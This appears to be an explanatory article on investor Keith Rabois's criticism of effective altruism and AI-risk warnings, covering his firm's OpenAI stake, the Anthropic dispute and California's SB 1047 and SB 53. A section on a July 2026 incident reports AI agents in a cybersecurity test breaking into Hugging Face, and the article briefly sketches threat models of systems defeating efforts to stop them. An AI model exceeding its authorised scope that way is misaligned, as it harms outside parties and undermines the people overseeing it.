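# Keith Rabois on effective altruism, AI risk and California's SB 1047

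## Who is Keith Rabois, and what is his stake in the argument over AI safety?

Keith Rabois (born 1969) is an American investor and former technology executive. He is a managing director at Khosla Ventures, a Californian venture capital firm that buys shares in young companies and profits if they grow. He criticizes both effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and people who warn that advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe. He also attacks AI safety regulation, mostly in short posts on X (formerly Twitter).

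Khosla Ventures was the first venture capital firm to invest in OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and the firm's stake is now worth billions of dollars. Anyone judging Rabois's argument about AI safety therefore also has to consider his firm's financial interest.

### From law to venture capital

After earning degrees at Stanford and Harvard, Rabois clerked for a federal appeals court, then spent nearly four years at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. In November 2000 he joined PayPal, the online payments company, where he worked on public affairs, policy and business deals. He left after two years, worked at the professional network LinkedIn from 2005 to 2007, and in 2010 became chief operating officer of Square, which lets small businesses take card payments. He resigned from Square in January 2013. *Ex-Square executive Keith Rabois joining Khosla Ventures* (Helft, 2013) reported his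 next move a month later. In 2014 he co-founded Opendoor, which buys and resells homes. He returned to it as non-executive chairman in September 2025, according to the profile site YesPress.

Khosla Ventures' own biography of him, *Keith Rabois*, credits him with leading the first institutional investments in the delivery company DoorDash and the lender Affirm, and with early personal investments in YouTube, Airbnb and Palantir. None of these is an AI laboratory. Rabois knows first-hand how companies start, raise money and deal with regulation. That experience is useful for judging what a law would cost start-ups, but much less useful for judging whether people could keep control of a machine smarter than they are.

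In February 2019 he left for Founders Fund, the investor Peter Thiel's firm. The two had known each other since Stanford, where Thiel co-founded a student newspaper that Rabois later wrote for, and both had worked at PayPal. Malik (2019), a writer and investor who knew Rabois professionally, thought the move was obvious and wondered why it had taken so long. By late January 2024 Rabois was back at Khosla Ventures, as Garfinkle noted in *Keith Rabois on Miami, ‘pirate’ founders, and Stanford’s irrelevance to Silicon Valley* (2024). In a podcast interview summarised in Deciphr's *20VC Exclusive Keith Rabois on Rejoining Khosla Ventures*, he said "I never really left in some senses," explaining that he had stayed in close contact with the partners and often invested alongside them.

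The main disputes came both before and after Rabois's return to Khosla Ventures in January 2024, which The Information covered in *Founders Fund’s Keith Rabois to Return to Khosla Ventures*. He was at Founders Fund in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, ruining the reputation of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's biggest donors. He was still there a year later, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, linked both events to the movement. Rabois was at Khosla Ventures, which had a large holding in OpenAI, during the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California bill on safety duties for developers of the largest AI models.

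### Effective altruism, existential risk and "doomers"

Effective altruism began with charity. Interviewing Holden Karnofsky for The New York Times (*Transcript*, 2021), the journalist Ezra Klein called the idea simple on one level, as an attempt to work out how to do the most good. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell in 2007 to find the charities that achieve the most with each dollar. Much of that work concerned the very poor, because a small sum that buys little in a rich country can prevent a death from malaria in a poor one.

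Some members of the movement then applied the same arithmetic to disasters, especially to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would not count, because the survivors could rebuild, but a permanent worldwide tyranny might, even if it killed few people.

About eight billion people are alive today, so a project that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation (8 billion × 0.000001). Counting future generations makes the figure enormous. A donor who accepts this, and who thinks that extinction is a real possibility and that money can make it less likely, will find few better causes. The argument depends heavily on those two beliefs, because the figure is worthless if nobody can estimate the probability or if the money changes nothing.

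Effective altruists became concerned with AI through a fear that machines more capable than people might pursue aims that no one could correct or stop. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) traced the influential form of this fear to academic and online debates that took shape among effective altruists and in the neighbouring rationalist movement, which is devoted to reasoning better. Karnofsky moved from working on poverty to working on AI, citing the size of the stakes, but still rated helping low-income people among the best things to work on.

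Karnofsky went on to help lead Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that paid for AI safety research and policy work alongside global health. Its main funders were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the field, has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traces much of their funding to a small circle of effective altruist donors, including Moskovitz, as Fortune (2025) reported. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became an adviser to President Trump, used her research to argue that the "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. His claim goes much further than the funding research, which can show who pays for advocacy, because people may distrust AI for reasons that no advocate gave them.

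"Doomer" is a dismissive label for people who think advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe. Few of them chose the label. It covers both someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in ten and wants companies to test their models, and someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain and wants all development to stop. An objection to the second view may not apply to the first. Even the critics who use the word disagree about what these people get wrong. Landau-Taylor complains that these activists, who want to slow AI down, have in practice sped it up.

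Effective altruists and doomers are also not the same people. Many effective altruists give to global health and have no strong view on AI, and many people who worry about AI have never been involved in the movement. Showing that effective altruists behaved badly therefore wouldn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

### The stake in OpenAI

Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019 for 5% of the company, at a valuation of $1 billion. He called it his largest first investment in 40 years "by a factor of two" (Mathews, 2023, *Vinod Khosla details how much his venture firm had on the line*). OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no clear commercial model, and Khosla wrote to his own investors to apologise for how foolhardy the deal looked (Lazarus, 2026, *OpenAI’s original VC bet*). In October 2024, shortly after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, Khosla Ventures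 raised another $405 million to invest in OpenAI.

Investors now value the company at $1.25 trillion, and it plans to list its shares in 2027, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Five per cent of that would be $62.5 billion. The original stake must have shrunk as a percentage, because OpenAI has since sold a great deal of new stock to others. But even if only a tenth of it were left, or 0.5 per cent of the company, it would be worth $6.25 billion, 125 times what Khosla paid.

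The bet also helps the firm raise money. Dina (2026), in *Khosla Ventures is raising up to $5.5bn, its biggest ever*, counted Khosla Ventures among a handful of firms that backed AI early and are now seeking record sums. By December 2026 the target had grown to $6.2 billion across three funds, according to a filing listed in FundOpsHQ's *FundOps Daily*. Khosla Ventures puts OpenAI first among the successes on its website.

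The firing of Altman in November 2023 showed how exposed the holding was. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the business, and Khosla admitted that he had invested without weighing what this meant. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit, and Mathews wrote that investors' shares could easily have become worthless if Altman had not returned. Khosla blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism in Khosla Ventures' *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. An OpenAI spokesman had denied that any board member was an effective altruist. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* quoted the denial but held that the directors had links to the movement.

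Founders Fund, where Rabois worked at the time, also had an interest in OpenAI. In January 2023 it agreed to buy OpenAI shares at a price that valued the company at $29 billion, The Information reported, though it declined to buy more when the valuation reached $86 billion. Its founder, Thiel, was also critical of the movement. At a private dinner shortly before the firing, he warned Altman that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff", according to The Decoder. Rabois thus moved between two firms whose founders both blamed effective altruists for trouble at OpenAI. Thiel's and Khosla's opinions don't establish what Rabois himself thought, but they show how common such a view was among the people he worked with.

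Rabois has personal as well as financial ties to Altman, who officiated at his wedding in 2018. By May 2025, six of Rabois's last 11 investments at Khosla Ventures were in AI, compared with none a year earlier, according to TBPN Digest's *Keith Rabois on founder mode, Airbnb's pivot, AI consolidation* (2025).

It is harder to say how much of this goes to Rabois himself. Partners in a venture firm usually take a share of the profits of particular funds, and Rabois left the firm in February 2019, the year of the OpenAI investment, and did not return for almost five years. It is unclear whether he has any share in the gain on that first $50 million. He clearly has an interest in the firm's standing and in the AI companies he has backed himself.

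### What an interest does to an argument

Suppose an investor in AI companies argues that a safety law would drive start-ups out of California. Whether he is right depends on the text of the law, the cost of complying with it and how founders respond. His shareholdings change none of these, so it is a mistake to reject his claim because he would profit if others accepted it. It would be the same mistake to reject a warning about AI because an effective altruist donor pays the salary of the person giving it.

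Rabois's financial interest matters a good deal when he gives only a verdict, because readers then have to rely on his judgement, and his firm stands to gain. It hardly matters once others have checked the reasons he gives. A financial interest can also affect which objections a sincere person notices and looks into.

Anything Rabois wrote about effective altruism when FTX fell came before Founders Fund's purchase of January 2023 and more than a year before his return to Khosla Ventures, so neither can easily explain it. Either could have influenced his 2024 posts. The influence may also run the other way, since people who expect great things of AI tend to invest in it. Khosla says he bet on OpenAI because he was convinced that AI would transform everything.

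Khosla Ventures owns part of OpenAI and also backs many small companies, so it is unclear which policy would benefit the firm financially. Safety duties for the largest developers would cost OpenAI money, but they might cost a smaller rival more, which would benefit OpenAI's shareholders. The same duties could hurt some of the small companies Khosla Ventures backs.

### Posts as evidence

Rabois posts as @rabois and describes himself as a contrarian. His statements, including those on AI, are short and categorical. YesPress reports that when he rejoined Opendoor as chairman, he said publicly that the company needed about 200 of its 1,400 employees, a claim specific enough to test over time.

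An exchange about micropayments (charges of a few cents to read an article, say) is more instructive. Rabois holds that they will never work, a claim that would look like bluster in a post. In the interview that TBPN Digest summarised, he had room to explain it. He said that digital content has gross margins above 90%, so transaction fees don't matter, and that the bother of paying stops people, a lesson he learned at PayPal. One can dispute this, but he gives a mechanism and draws on some experience, which a reader who had seen only his conclusion would not have guessed.

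The same may be true of his posts on AI. When a post gives only a verdict, its author may still have reasons, but even a sympathetic reader can't assume they are good ones. Anyone who fills in the missing steps from Thiel's or Khosla's remarks, or from general free-market thinking, is reconstructing an argument and should not present it as what Rabois thinks.

A post by Rabois is decent evidence of what he was willing to say in public, when and about whom, and a run of posts over several years can show whether he is consistent. A post is poor evidence of how sure he is or what would change his mind. A sentence of scorn for doomers could equally come from a man who puts the chance of catastrophe at zero or from one who puts it at 2% and thinks the proposed remedies are worse than the risk. Those two men should give quite different answers about what a government ought to do. Some of the harsh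 tone may also be salesmanship, since a venture capitalist on X is writing partly for founders who might one day want his money, and a reputation for blunt, unfashionable opinions could help him stand out.

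## Why does he reject effective altruism and warnings of AI catastrophe?

Rabois's best-documented objection to warnings of AI catastrophe is that the people who give them don't act as if they believe them. In October 2025 he directed it at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. "If Anthropic actually believed their rhetoric about safety," he wrote on X, "they can always shut down the company." He added, "And lobby then." CryptoPolitan, which reported the post, noted that Rabois's husband serves in the Trump administration, which was quarrelling with Anthropic at the time.

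The short post contains an argument as well as a jibe. His reasons for rejecting effective altruism itself are harder to document. When FTX failed, and again when OpenAI's board fired Altman, the press reported what other investors said about the movement. Critics still use those arguments, which came from the other investors rather than Rabois.

### The quarrel over Anthropic

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic to build safer AI. In October 2025 another co-founder, Jack Clark, published an essay about his fear of the technology. He wrote that AI systems develop more complicated goals as they get smarter, and that they behave strangely when those goals don't quite match what people want. He also saw early signs of AI systems helping to design their successors. He proposed only telling the public what worries the companies, asking people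 how they feel, and basing a policy on the answers.

Sacks replied on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a company shapes rules to serve itself and burden its rivals. Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he thought was damaging start-ups.

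Rabois joined in that same week, and CNBC's *As Anthropic tries to keep pace with OpenAI* treated his post as part of the dispute. Anthropic had opposed a Trump-backed plan to block state AI rules for ten years and had endorsed SB 53, a California transparency law. OpenAI had lobbied for lighter rules. Rabois was proposing to shut down Anthropic, the main rival of OpenAI, which his own firm partly owns.

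Safety rules can hurt start-ups more than large companies, as Sacks charged. If a rule costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue loses 0.1 per cent of its revenue, while a start-up with $20 million loses half. Clark answered that the rules should include a size threshold to protect start-ups. Anthropic and its largest competitors would then bear the cost, and small companies would pay nothing. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder, and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

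The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #138 Part 2* that the charge was absurd given Anthropic's record. Anthropic had asked for SB 1047 to be much weaker and even then did not endorse it. SB 53 was the only state bill he could remember the company endorsing outright, and Sacks had praised that bill a week earlier as a possible model for a national law. Mowshowitz added that a company trying to capture its regulators would hardly defy the White House.

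He has taken a side in this dispute, but the point about SB 53 is difficult for Sacks to answer. But Anthropic may also gain commercially from its stance. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) pointed out that the company's work on regulation may help it recruit researchers who care about safety. Axios also raised the question of hypocrisy on both sides, since Anthropic expresses fear of AI while spending billions to advance it, and Sacks complains of regulatory capture while he and others on the White House AI team come from wealthy Silicon Valley interests.

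Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, where Rabois once worked, defended Anthropic in the dispute (Nolan, 2025). In August 2026, Amodei was still answering similar critics. He said that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to think all regulation slows technology and ends in regulatory capture, while people elsewhere see it as a check on corporate power, and that both views are too simple (Fortune, 2026).

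### Would a sincere company shut down?

Rabois seems to argue that Anthropic doesn't believe its own claim that AI might cause a catastrophe, because it builds AI and nobody who believed that claim would.

The weak step in this argument is the assumption that nobody who believed AI could cause a catastrophe would build it. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese laboratories would carry on, so a believer has to compare the world with Anthropic to the world without it. Suppose the company's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if Anthropic closes. If they think staying open would lower it to 17%, because other companies copy the safety methods Anthropic develops, they should stay open, however frightened they are. If they think staying open would raise it to 23%, because one more rich competitor makes everybody hurry, they should close.

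These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones well, but they show that the disagreement is about whether Anthropic's presence makes the race safer or faster. Landau-Taylor's complaint that AI doomers have sped up the technology they fear is an argument that it makes the race faster. Rabois's post doesn't address the question, and without an answer, the company's survival is very weak evidence of what its founders believe. The reply is also dangerous, because any company can use it to excuse almost anything.

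"And lobby then" suggests a better version of the argument. A company that asks for rules on its own industry has a conflict of interest and can be accused of trying to hobble competitors. Closing would remove that conflict, but its former staff would lose most of what makes lawmakers listen to them, including access to the newest models and the money to study them.

Some people have come close to doing what Rabois asked, at least for themselves. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and posted his reasons on X. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and of gambling with people's lives. He also insisted that the fear was real: "This is not a marketing stunt." He wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press, and that he had heard the same people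 express fear in private. One man's account can't settle whether his colleagues' fear is real, but he was far better placed than Rabois to know what they believed, and he had just broken with them.

Other critics of Anthropic also start from the danger of AI. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Activists in the group Stop AI oppose ever creating a superintelligent machine. These critics might welcome Anthropic's closure, but they would also want OpenAI to close, which an investor in OpenAI is unlikely to support. The same tension exists within Anthropic's own circle. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described the company as losing allies who had helped to make it.

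There is other evidence that the warnings are sincere. Mowshowitz quoted an OpenAI employee, known online as Roon, who said of Anthropic's people that "it's obvious they are sincere". As an employee of a rival, Roon had no evident reason to flatter them. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) pointed out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and in some cases before the industry existed.

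Alexander also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Researchers who build AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects, so their estimates may be unreliable. But a motive peculiar to Anthropic can't explain these academics' concern, which would remain if Anthropic closed.

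Even proof that Anthropic is insincere would not settle whether AI is dangerous. A doctor who smokes may not take his own advice seriously, but smoking still causes cancer. If Rabois's argument worked, it would be a reason to stop taking Anthropic's word, and readers would have to look at the evidence about AI for themselves.

In an exchange in September 2023, Rabois was also "highly skeptical" that Anthropic would be worth $5 billion within ten years. Investors valued it at $183 billion by October 2025, and by November 2026, with almost seven of the ten years left, it was a public company worth about $1 trillion, 200 times the figure he doubted. The forecast was badly wrong, which counts against his judgement of how much customers would pay for AI. But it isn't evidence about AI risk, because a company can become enormously valuable whether its product is safe or dangerous.

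### Does FTX discredit the movement's claims about AI?

FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their deposits and the exchange could not pay them. Bankman-Fried had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use customers' money, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Because he had promised his fortune to effective altruist causes, people blamed the movement within days. A co-founder of Facebook blamed his effective altruist mindset for the trouble, according to *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried's 'effective altruism' mindset for FTX troubles* (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022).

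One complaint concerns the judgement of the movement's leaders. *How Effective Altruism Power Brokers Helped Make Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), an opinion article, drew on reporting by Time that people had warned them as early as 2018 that Bankman-Fried was a liar. Staff at Alameda had tried to push him out. The article complained that William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of the movement, still kept praising him in public. MacAskill resigned from FTX's charitable fund when the exchange failed. He said that Bankman-Fried had deceived him and wrote of his "sadness and self-hatred for falling for this deception" (Fortune, 2022).

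More caution was possible, since the trustees of Our World in Data, a research publisher, turned down money from the same fund after making their own checks. Anyone who believed in AI risk only because MacAskill and his colleagues vouched for it had good reason to reconsider in November 2022. But none of the technical evidence on AI risk came from FTX, and estimating what a machine might do requires different evidence from judging a donor's character.

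A deeper complaint is about how effective altruists reason. A donor who cares only about the average amount he will be able to give away would accept a bet that doubles his fortune 51 times in 100 and otherwise wipes it out, because it gains him 2% on average. By the same logic, he would keep accepting it. After ten rounds, his average fortune would be 22% larger than at the start, but the chance that he had any money left would be about one in 840. Someone who reasons this way about his own money may come to do the same with his customers' money.

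Whether Bankman-Fried thought this way or used the movement as cover, his example is a fair reason to distrust arguments that multiply a tiny probability by a vast number of future lives. Some arguments for working on existential risk take that form, but most warnings about AI don't need to. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction, as many of the surveyed researchers do, can conclude from ordinary prudence that companies should be careful, without counting people who haven't been born.

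The wealth of the movement's donors doesn't count against the warnings, as Adelstein, a defender of effective altruism, told Fortune in 2025, but it doesn't support them either.

### Did effective altruism cause Altman's firing?

Roberts opened his article on the OpenAI crisis by comparing the company to FTX, another start-up founded by a man named Sam, which had fallen into crisis the previous November. The similarity is limited, because FTX's founder stole from customers, while OpenAI's board used its ordinary power to dismiss a chief executive.

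Khosla made the strongest version of the charge against the directors in The Information during the crisis, in an article that disclosed his firm's investment in OpenAI. He argued that the "religion" of effective altruism, misapplied, could have delayed enormous benefits, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also argued that the best companies follow the founders who risked everything, and he mocked the job title that one director, Helen Toner, held at a Georgetown research centre.

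The mockery needs no answer. The harm from delay is a serious concern, because people who would have benefited from a technology lose out while they wait for it. But it bears on whether the directors acted wisely, not on why they acted. These were also Khosla's arguments, made two months before Rabois rejoined his firm.

The board itself said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner said the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", according to Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*. In a May 2024 podcast interview she said, for example, that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the firing for OpenAI's new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found a breakdown of trust and ruled out concern about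 product safety or the pace of development as the cause.

Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* listed six directors at the time: Altman, his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and the outsiders Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Toner and McCauley had worked in the effective altruism movement, but removing Altman took four votes, so they could not have done it without Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora.

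Effective altruism may still have made a difference. A director who thinks her company could build something catastrophic will worry more than most about a chief executive she can't trust, and may act sooner. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and a month before the firing she had published a paper that praised Anthropic for holding back the release of Claude. So her beliefs could have made a dispute about candour seem more serious to her without causing it. The evidence supports that possibility, but not Khosla's account of directors acting on a creed.

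The board handled the firing badly, and its failure to explain itself let others supply their own explanations. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson regretted the board's silence in *Sad times for AI safety*. He also wrote that many people thought later events had vindicated the directors' fear that Altman would move OpenAI far from its nonprofit mission. An ordinary charity trustee might have shared that fear, which was about who controlled the company.

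### The break-in of July 2026

The points above concern the people who give the warnings, but an incident in July 2026 provided some evidence about the AI systems themselves. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Clark's essay of the previous October, which Sacks called fear-mongering, had warned that capable systems would behave strangely when their goals didn't quite fit the situation. Agents that carry a hacking test into another company's computers are behaving strangely, so it's no longer reasonable to dismiss that warning as a sales pitch. Extinction is a much larger claim. The kind of catastrophe Coxon fears would require systems that could gain lasting control of resources and defeat people's efforts to stop them, and one break-in during a test doesn't show that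 AI systems can do this.

The incident also makes Rabois's challenge to Anthropic harder to dismiss. If a leading laboratory's agents can break into another company during a test, then Anthropic, which builds the same kind of agents, owes the public a better reason for continuing than that its rivals would.

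## What did he say against SB 1047, and what did he want from Washington?

Rabois's objections to SB 1047 are unknown. The main press accounts of the 2024 fight quote other investors and the large AI companies, but not him. His views on national politics are better documented. He raised money for Donald Trump's 2024 campaign, and a month after the election he explained on a podcast why he admired how Trump makes decisions. He also said he hoped for American economic strength and for successful business people to enter government.

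The bill's text is public, though, so anyone can check which of the common complaints about it were true. The administration has also had almost two years to show what its supporters got in return for their money.

### The bill the legislature passed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander traced part of the bill's origin to a woman who hadn't known that states had senators and who worked out her pitch on the drive to Wiener's office. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August.

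Until 2027, the bill would have covered a new model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power. It would also have covered a modified version of such a model if the modification cost more than $10 million and took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Probably no model on sale in 2024 met these conditions, though the next generation was likely to. A start-up that spent $5 million training a new model would have spent one-twentieth of the $100 million threshold.

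Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. It had to publish the plan with sensitive parts removed. Before releasing the model, it had to test whether the model could cause or seriously assist a "critical harm", such as an attack with a biological weapon that killed many people, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers and set up a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. It did not require anyone to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

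The bill's central duty was to take "reasonable care" that the model did not create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This is the ordinary standard of negligence law, under which courts compare what a developer did with what a careful one would have done in the same position. A developer whose model helped an attacker would have a good defence if it had tested thoroughly and installed sensible safeguards, but not if it had skipped the tests.

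California's attorney general could sue over most violations only after they had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a $100 million model. The maximum for later violations was 30%. The bill gave members of the public no new right to sue, though a victim could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

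### Which objections were true of the text?

The date of any post about the bill matters because Wiener amended it several times, and a complaint that was fair in March could be wrong by September.

The worry about start-ups had some basis at first. Senator Scott Wiener promised in his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that the duties would not apply to start-ups with less powerful models. But the first version had no cost threshold, and computing power gets cheaper every year, so critics could reasonably fear that the bill would soon cover small companies. Wiener largely answered this concern in June by adding the $100 million condition. A few young companies raise enough to spend that much on training one model, but they can also afford lawyers.

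The startup investor Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail for "failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false", according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. The bill at the time required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so they could have gone to prison for deliberately lying to the state, but not for failing to foresee misuse.

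On 13 August, Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to AI Bill 1047* (2024) still listed criminal penalties and a new regulatory agency among the critics' complaints. Two days later an Assembly committee removed both, leaving a small board inside an existing agency. Critics had also read the bill's demand for "reasonable assurance" of safety as requiring a guarantee, and the committee replaced it with a standard of reasonable care. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz considered many of the changes strict improvements. An opponent writing in From the New World said the bill had gone from "nuking silicon valley thrice, to only nuking it twice", and complained that Wiener could have made the same changes in April.

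The objection about open models remained serious even after the amendments. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can download and alter them, and the company can't recall them. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that one of the bill's provisions would "devastate the open-source community". Transformer called this false, and the final shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer still controlled.

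But the duty of reasonable care extended to cheap modifications made by other people. If someone spent $50,000 removing a published model's safeguards and then used the model in an attack, the original developer might have been liable. Some companies might therefore have stopped publishing their weights, which would have hurt start-ups that build on free models. A commenter on Mowshowitz's guide also worried that any good coding model could do $500 million of damage because so much software is insecure. Supporters could reply that a developer should consider such misuse before releasing a model it can't take back. Both sides had a point, and the law's effect would have depended on how courts interpreted "reasonable".

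Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI, in which Rabois's firm has a large stake, warned that the bill could make businesses leave California. Wiener answered that the law would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. A developer that moved to Texas would have had the same duties unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

That is a good answer to the claim that companies would move to escape this particular law, but a weaker one to the claim that founders leave places they consider hostile to business. Rabois himself had moved from California to Miami by late 2020, more than three years before Wiener introduced the bill.

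Opponents also attacked the people behind the bill. Fortune (2024) reported in July that the Center for AI Safety, whose director supported the bill, received money from Open Philanthropy. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, responded to a list of supporters linked to effective altruism with "EA just doing EA things." His remark is similar in tone to Rabois's posts about Anthropic, but it makes no claim about the bill's text.

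### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main stated reason was that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This was almost the opposite of investors' complaint that the bill covered too much. Newsom also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

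Newsom pointed out in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he credited the state's research institutions and "free-spirited cultivation of intellectual freedom". Mowshowitz, who quoted the message in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found this explanation laughable. Newsom may have given more weight to the industry's lobbying than he said, and Nancy Pelosi, a powerful figure in his own party, had urged him to reject the bill. Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Opponents can count the veto as a political victory, but Newsom's stated reasons don't support the argument that the bill would have hurt start-ups.

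### SB 53 as a test

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Senator Scott Wiener. According to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Wiener's office, it requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety plans and report the most serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The bill followed the recommendations of a group of experts Newsom convened after the veto. It took effect in January 2026.

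OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, and both have become much more valuable since Newsom signed the law. Anyone who predicted in 2024 that leading laboratories would leave if California passed any safety law was wrong.

It is harder to say how start-ups have fared, but SB 53 is very unlikely to have hurt them directly, because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 1047 had no such revenue test.

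SB 53 is a poor stand-in for SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. It does not require developers to get outside audits or to be able to shut a model down. It also creates no duty of reasonable care, so a company that publishes a plan and follows it faces little more legal risk than before. The large developers had mostly been publishing such plans already, so the extra cost was small.

The AI boom also makes the result hard to interpret, because a law could have driven away some activity unnoticed while investors were putting record sums into the industry. SB 53 shows that California could regulate frontier models, the most capable of their time, without losing the companies that make them, but the effects of SB 1047's liability rule are still unknown.

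### Rabois and the 2024 election

Rabois was conservative long before some technology investors moved to the right in 2024. He advised Dan Quayle's Republican presidential campaign in 1999, and Jewish Insider (2024) called him "a longtime conservative". AI therefore isn't needed to explain his support for a Republican candidate in 2024.

He gave $250,000 to the Trump 47 Committee and $100,000 to Right for America, another pro-Trump group, according to the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government. Two smaller gifts brought the total to $361,600. He later gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

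In September 2024, while SB 1047 was awaiting Newsom's decision, Rabois co-hosted a New York fundraising lunch where JD Vance, Trump's running mate, appeared. The other hosts were Rabois's husband, Jacob Helberg, and a banker, Jonathan Burkan. It was an event of the campaign's Jewish Leadership Coalition. JNS's *Vance appears at Jewish Leadership Coalition fundraiser in New York City* quotes only Helberg, and the quoted remarks are about Israel, Iran and the Democrats, not AI.

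Vance had already made his view of AI rules public at a Senate hearing in July 2024, where he worried that large technology companies were using talk of danger to pursue regulatory capture. Anyone who supported him that autumn could expect him to resist laws like SB 1047. It is unclear whether this mattered to Rabois, since the stated purpose of the lunch was reason enough for him to host it.

### What he hoped for from Trump

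In December 2024, Rabois said on the All-In Podcast episode *Trump's Cabinet, Google's Quantum Chip, Apple's iOS Flop* that he loved politics but would not take a government job for perhaps another decade, because an investor who left technology for a few years could never catch up. Helberg was about to become the State Department's senior official for economic affairs, a job whose aim Rabois described as rebuilding American strength through business.

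He thought government would benefit from successful people, as long as they oversaw industries they hadn't come from and didn't plan to enter afterwards. He set this condition because he could see why critics objected to officials regulating their friends' companies. The rule is sensible, and it counts against one of the most important appointments for AI. Trump had just chosen Sacks, a venture capitalist and one of the podcast's regular hosts, to lead his policy on AI and cryptocurrency.

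Rabois also said that before investing, he asks experts what makes an idea "metaphysically impossible". If they can't name a specific fact, he ignores them and goes ahead. He admired Trump for a similar habit of asking why Washington does things the way it does.

The rule suits a venture capitalist, who can lose only what he invests and may make a hundred times as much. It would be a bad way to decide whether to release a dangerous technology, because the losses could be far larger than the developer's stake and would fall mostly on other people. Rabois was talking about start-ups, and he may well use a different standard for public safety.

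Three months later, in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Keith Rabois on Ramp's moat, humanoid robot risks from China* (2025), he said that China was ahead in humanoid robots and was selling them below cost. He predicted that the Trump administration would restrict them on national security grounds. So he does not seem to assume that government should leave technology alone. He was also willing to disagree with the administration, and in the same interview was sceptical of its plan for a cryptocurrency reserve.

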